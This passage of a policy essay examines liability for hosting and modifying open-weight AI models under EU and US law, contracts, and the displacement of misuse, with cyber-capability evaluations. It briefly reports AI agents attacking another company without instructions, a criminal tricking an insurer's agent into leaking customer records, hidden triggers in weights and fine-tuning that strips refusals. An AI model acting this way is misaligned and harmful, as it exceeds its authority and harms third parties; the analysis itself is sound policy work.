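A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that misses the deadline for implementing it, an injured customer has to sue under the old national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

Even after full transposition, the customers in the original example will have no European rule that makes negligence easier to prove. The European Commission proposed such a rule in 2022, in the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability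 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers remained split over reviving the rules.

### How US law treats hosts and modifiers

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new kind of claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company.

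In the example, AB 316 plainly covers the developer, the fine-tuning service and the insurer. A managed inference service arguably uses the model when it runs it for others, while an infrastructure provider probably doesn't. The insurer would blame the criminal, which AB 316 allows, so the law would matter more in a case like the July intrusion into Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions to do so.

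Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A repository can probably rely on it when users upload harmful text. A host that runs a model has a weaker case, because the protection does not cover information that a company is partly responsible for creating, and the host's servers generate the model's output. The host could argue that it adds nothing of its own, since the developer supplied the model and the customer wrote the prompt.

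No federal appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 protects text generated by AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it would not, but his remark is not binding. Section 230 would matter little for the insurer's leak, because the customers' complaint is about poor security rather than publishing.

The most relevant court decision on shared responsibility is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot heavily, took his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. The judge also allowed claims against Google, including one that treated it as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The decision suggests that a company can face a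 product claim over a model inside someone else's app. However, Google had much closer ties to Character Technologies than an ordinary host has to its customers.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would assign responsibility more directly by letting people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. A company that deploys a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

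### What SB 1047 would have changed

SB 1047, a bill that nearly became law in California in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

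Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Above that threshold, whoever fine-tuned the model would have counted as the developer of a new one. A large fine-tune of 3 × 10^20 operations would have fallen short by a factor of 100,000, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all derivatives. Open-weight developers objected that they could not control what others did with a model after downloading it. The bill partly met this objection by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

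SB 1047 would also have regulated operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 22,000 B200s at 8-bit precision. This would have covered AWS but probably few specialist inference services. Before a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and assess whether the customer planned to train one. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models.

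Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, omitted both the liability for derivatives and the duties for clusters.

### The shelved order on Chinese models

In 2025, the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The article's account relies on one anonymous source close to the administration. Axios published no draft of the order, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions.

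The order was one of several ideas under discussion. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, and the NSA and the White House's cyber director considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models. According to a second source, the Commerce Department also circulated draft rules within the administration, based on the department's powers over domestic supply chains. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these efforts.

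Some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left, and interest revived in 2026 when Kimi K3 proved nearly as good as American models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* later reported that the administration's voluntary framework for testing new models excludes open ones. The administration has not decided what to do about Chinese models.

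The reported terms would have been very hard to meet. Even a host with secure servers can't guarantee that a trillion-weight model has no hidden trigger, so it would have been insuring its customers against a risk nobody can measure. AWS or Microsoft might have accepted the terms for a higher price, but a small service like DeepInfra would probably have dropped Chinese models.

It is also unclear whom the host would have had to pay. A president cannot normally create a right for private people to sue, so the order would have needed to rely on existing powers, for example by attaching conditions to the use of foreign technology. The order might not have covered the insurer's leak, because the criminal tricked the agent without breaching the cloud company's security, and an American model could just as easily have had the same weakness.

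### How contracts shift the cost

The companies' contracts determine who pays among themselves. Developers usually license the weights "as is", without any warranty. Apache 2.0, for example, lets a host promise its own customers more, but the host must then indemnify the model's contributors against any claims that result from that promise.

Cloud companies limit their liability in similar ways. AWS's standard customer agreement has long capped damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the insurer pays €10,000 a month, the cap is €120,000, or 6% of the €2 million it might owe its customers. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

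Some contracts include an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's legal costs and damages. The AI indemnities that cloud companies advertise mostly cover copyright claims, and often only for their own models. They would not pay for the leak. Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may also have no indemnity for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output, though managed inference services may offer some protection. Customers often have to indemnify the cloud company too, for instance if someone sues it over what the customer's users did.

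The contract also assigns security tasks, typically leaving the customer to manage its own credentials, permissions and data. The cloud company will cite these terms after the leak, because the insurer chose to let the agent email anyone. Reed Smith recommends checking that contracts specify who supplies safety updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a lawsuit. For a fine-tuned model, that information should include the test results and a copy of the version that was running.

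Businesses can also pass losses to their clients. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. The new Product Liability Directive would not change this, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

These terms do not bind the 20,000 customers whose records leaked unless those customers agreed to them. A contract between the insurer and the cloud company cannot cap what the customers may claim from either. An indemnity from a small fine-tuning service is worth little if the service has no insurance and few assets.

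### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For AI, this is often a better guide than asking who built the model, but the party best placed to avoid the harm at low cost varies with the type of harm.

The developer knows most about how the model was trained, and correcting a flaw before release can help every later user. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a popular base model can cause related failures in many products at once. Thousands of deployers would waste effort looking for the same flaw separately, and they would find it hard to insure against. But if the developer had to pay for all harm others caused with the weights after release, it could reliably protect itself only by not publishing them.

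The case for holding the modifier liable is simpler, because it changed the model and can test the result cheaply. However, many modifiers are small firms or anonymous uploaders who could never pay €2 million. Making them liable would encourage the solvent ones to test but would often leave victims without compensation.

Hosts are easier to find and often have more money. A managed inference service also processes every prompt and can stop a customer within minutes. But it doesn't know what the customer is allowed to do with its own data, and an infrastructure provider knows even less. For all the cloud company knew, an email containing 20,000 records could have been a routine transfer to an auditor. It could find out only by inspecting its customers' work much more closely, and many customers use open-weight models to avoid that inspection.

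The deployer chooses the task, the data and the agent's permissions. In the example, the insurer could have prevented nearly all the harm by restricting the agent to one policy, without understanding anything about the weights. The objection is much stronger for a small clinic that buys a finished product, because the clinic can't test the model or negotiate with AWS and may not know which model it is using.

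For leaks like this one, the deployer should probably bear most of the cost, with a share for a modifier that skipped a cheap test. The host is more plausibly the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply when it ignores repeated alerts about a customer who is writing ransomware. Injured people shouldn't have to establish each company's share before they can recover anything. The GDPR and the Product Liability Directive let them claim the full amount from any one of the companies liable for the same damage, which then has to pursue the others. That protects victims, but if the fine-tuning service is bankrupt and the developer is out of reach, the insurer or the cloud company will have to pay their shares as well.

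## Whether duties on hosts reduce misuse

According to the displacement objection, a duty to refuse dangerous customers costs hosts money and only changes where the misuse happens. For example, if DeepInfra closed the account of a customer who was using Kimi K3.1 Pro to write ransomware, the customer could download the same weights and run them elsewhere, or sign up with another host.

The argument that refused customers will move to another host holds only if the customer intends harm, can get an equally useful model elsewhere and finds the move worth the trouble. Suppose hosts turn away 60 would-be criminals. If 55 find the same help elsewhere, the refusals have stopped 5 people. If only 20 do, the refusals have stopped 40.

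No published study appears to have measured how much AI misuse moves to another host when one host blocks it. Research on ordinary crime is mildly encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as cameras and better locks, and found that crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of cases. But a customer blocked by one inference service may only have to change a web address and an API key to use another, which is easier than finding another street to burgle. Eleven services sell Kimi K3 at similar prices, so a host that acts alone probably prevents very little misuse.

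If all 11 refused, the customer would have to run the model without them, which is considerably harder.

### What it costs to run the weights yourself

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, or 500 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, each with 141 GB of fast memory, has 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit model fits with 128 GB left for the conversations it is processing.

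The leading open-weight models are larger. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* puts the published files of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, at about 1,560 GB. That is too much for one such server:

1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1

K3 therefore needs at least 12 of these accelerators, which in practice means two servers. The table uses an illustrative rental price of $4 per accelerator per hour. Actual prices vary with the provider and contract length, and the totals change in proportion.

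| Model | Size of the weights | Accelerators | Rent per day | Rent per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 4 | $384 | $11,520 |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 8 | $768 | $23,040 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 16 | $1,536 | $46,080 |
| Kimi K3 on the cluster Moonshot recommends | 1,560 GB | 64 | $6,144 | $184,320 |

Few criminals need the model for a month, so the monthly figures overstate this obstacle. Renting two servers for a weekend would cost $3,072. Someone who wants a million tokens of output could pay DeepInfra $9.50. Without access to hosts, they could rent the two servers for four hours for $256, which is 27 times as much but still less than the price of a cheap laptop.

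Users can also run K3 on less hardware. Compressing it to 2 bits per weight would shrink it to about 700 GB, small enough to fit on one server, though such coarse rounding usually makes a model worse. Users can also keep most of the weights in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but much slower.

### Which misusers give up

Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The user has to link two servers, install the right version of the serving software and run a very large model across both. Moonshot publishes the commands, so a competent engineer could do this, but most chatbot users could not.

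Renting machines also requires having an account with an infrastructure provider and paying it. This leaves a trail unless the user has stolen cloud credentials. A customer who rents 16 accelerators for a weekend looks like any start-up running a trial, whereas one who rents 64 for months stands out.

| Misuser | Likely response if most hosts refuse | Effect of the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person who wants a few answers | Rewords the request, tries a small model or gives up | Possibly large |
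| Small-time fraudster | Runs a smaller model at home, which can write phishing emails well enough | Small |
| Organized criminal group | Rents or steals machines | Some delay and cost, and perhaps a trail |
| State intelligence service | Uses its own machines | Almost none |

These are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit Ansari's ratings of how well controls on inference work against different opponents.

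Refusals by hosts may do more to prevent amateur bioterrorism than ransomware. Serious hackers tend to be able to set up their own servers. In biology, the worry is partly about someone who has the intent but lacks the knowledge. Such a person gains the most from a model and may be least able to run a large one alone. But a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so a measure that stops most attempts may still not be enough.

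### How capable the downloadable models are

Displacement matters more as the models that anyone can download become more dangerous. Nearly all the recent public evidence is about hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward turning a known flaw into a working attack. It used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed-weight models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

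The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while two closed-weight models did so in six and seven of ten.

The institutes turned off the US models' outside safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Real networks should be harder to attack, since the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders deliberately left open.

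#### Months behind the closed models

A common measure of the gap is the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earliest closed-weight model with a similar score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this measure for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI's own tests also matched it to Opus 4.6. On a simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

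*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) assessed GLM-5.3 using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack.

The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. They did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one network had live antivirus software on every machine and that a successful run cost about $42. Moonshot had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, but this evidently did not keep the model from reaching this level.

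Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag in days, using a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

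| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three better-defended networks | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights in November |
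| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

These numbers could be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The numbers could also be too large, because AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models in its July tests and so probably underestimated them slightly.

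Open-weight models can also become much more dangerous while staying the same number of months behind closed-weight models. AISI measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, and thinks the gap has broadly held since then. But in spring 2026, closed-weight models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, so an open-weight model five months behind in late 2026 can do much more damage than one five months behind at the start of the year.

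#### Whether harm has followed

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published, revealing where the flaws were, but had not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click, at about $1,000 per release. A criminal could afford this whether or not they used a host.

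In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that such abilities quickly lead to disaster. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Claude Mythos, whose announcement in April caused alarm, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous. He points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter in favor of open weights, so he is not a neutral observer.

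The lack of visible harm is some evidence against the more dramatic predictions. But victims of an attack rarely learn which model the attacker used, and a host that keeps no prompts couldn't tell them. Visible harm may also come later, once more criminals have learned to use the models.

#### How long hosts remain a bottleneck

The hardware barrier does not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year or less. Combined with a lag of four to seven months before a large open-weight model reaches the same level, this gives a rough estimate of how long hosts can make a difference:

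12 − 7 = 5 months
12 − 4 = 8 months

So for each new level of ability, there may be at most five to eight months when people can download the model but most cannot run it themselves. The home-computer finding is about general ability and is more than a year old, so the figure for hacking could be quite different. Still, a few extra months would give software makers time to fix flaws.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

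In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 set off a public argument about open weights. On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly training on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had denied such accusations the day before. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration defended open-weight models in general but threatened sanctions for large-scale distillation. Those sanctions would target how Chinese companies train their models, so they would do little to reduce misuse of the models.

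On July 24, a group of companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories have grown from 25 to more than 200, many of them hosts, including Amazon, Baseten, CoreWeave, Fireworks AI and Together AI. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but does not address what hosts should do about their own customers.

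Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected a ban on US companies using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead, he wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

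Amodei's argument against a ban is similar to the displacement objection, but it doesn't fully apply to duties on hosts. A ban would restrict which models a business may use, while a duty to check customers would apply to a legitimate business whose customers may include criminals. Whether that duty works depends on where those criminals can go if a host turns them away.

He disagrees with the letter about who gains from wide access. He fears a model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. This seems a stronger example than hacking, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of learning about it.

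David Sacks, the White House adviser, sees Anthropic's approach as "regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) reported that he accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, though, and the letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, and hosts earn money from every request.

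Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight models, proposes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer would first give a limited group access through an interface, then offer monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Vetted users could also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. During these stages, the developer can watch for misuse and revoke access, while defenders get time to fix their systems.

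Staged release would largely solve the displacement problem while the weights stayed private, because a refused customer could not download them. A host that offered the model during this time could control access to it. However, the proposal is vague about what evidence should move a model to the next stage, and the company behind it sells a fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends. The company tested the worst case for its own Inkling models by training versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than other open-weight models, so the company released the weights.

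Tse and colleagues are the most optimistic about hosts. They see customer checks and usage monitoring by repositories and hosts as the main controls left once the weights are public. AISI is more cautious, writing that nobody can apply monitoring, filters and bans universally after release. Both can be right, since the best control left can still miss many people. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to reserve powerful hacking tools for harmless users, and advises organizations to prepare for attackers who have them, which is sensible whatever hosts do.

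### What strict duties would cost

The fixed costs of customer checks take a larger share of revenue from small companies. If identity checks, reviewers and lawyers cost $1 million a year, a host with $10 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance. A large cloud company with $10 billion in revenue could spend ten times as much, and that would be only 0.1% of its revenue. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about Anthropic's proposals, warns that limits on access may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

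Exempting small hosts, as California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, would make those hosts an obvious choice for misusers. Basing the duty on the model's abilities instead of the host's size would avoid this. A small host could then avoid the cost of compliance by not offering the few most dangerous models, though it would lose the customers who most want them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that customers who move may also become harder to monitor. If a criminal leaves a host that keeps logs for one that keeps none, or for a rented server, police lose evidence they could have used.

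Security professionals worry most about losing defensive uses. Attackers can avoid a host's rules by leaving, while a legitimate security team may have a contract, an approved supplier and no time to set up servers. A strict filter could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face had this problem during the July intrusion, when commercial services blocked its logs and it turned to GLM-5.2. After releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetting security teams in advance would reduce the harm to defenders.

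### Duties that work even if customers can leave

The displacement objection is about people who want to do harm. Many of a host's security duties protect other people, and releasing the weights publicly hardly weakens the case for those duties. If an insurer's claim files leak from a host's badly secured log, the insurer is harmed even though it could have run Kimi itself.

| Duty | Whom it mainly protects | Whether displacement defeats it |
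|---|---|---|
| Check the weights and patch the servers | Customers | No |
| Keep customers' data apart and secure the logs | Customers and the people in their data | No |
| Cap spending on each key | The key's owner | No for the owner's bill; the thief may find another key |
| Limit what hosted agents can do | Customers and outsiders | No, if the customer is honest |
| Test fine-tuned models for lost refusals | Customers who weakened a model by accident, and their users | Only if the customer wanted the refusals gone |
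| Check identities, filter requests and suspend misusers | Outsiders | Yes, as far as the misuser can get the model elsewhere |
| Keep records for investigators | Victims of past misuse | Not for misuse that already happened on the host; yes for what happens after the misuser leaves |

The duties that protect customers bring their full benefit even if a regulator imposes them on one host at a time. A host that improves its server security makes its own customers safer even if every competitor remains careless.

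Duties to prevent misuse are much more effective when nearly all hosts share them. This is a reason to limit them to a short list of models, since hosts in several countries might agree to that and few honest customers would notice. The best candidates are models that nearly match the leading closed models in hacking or biology and are too large for most people to run. Once an equally capable model can run on a home computer, checking the larger model's customers stops almost no one, and lawmakers could let that duty expire.
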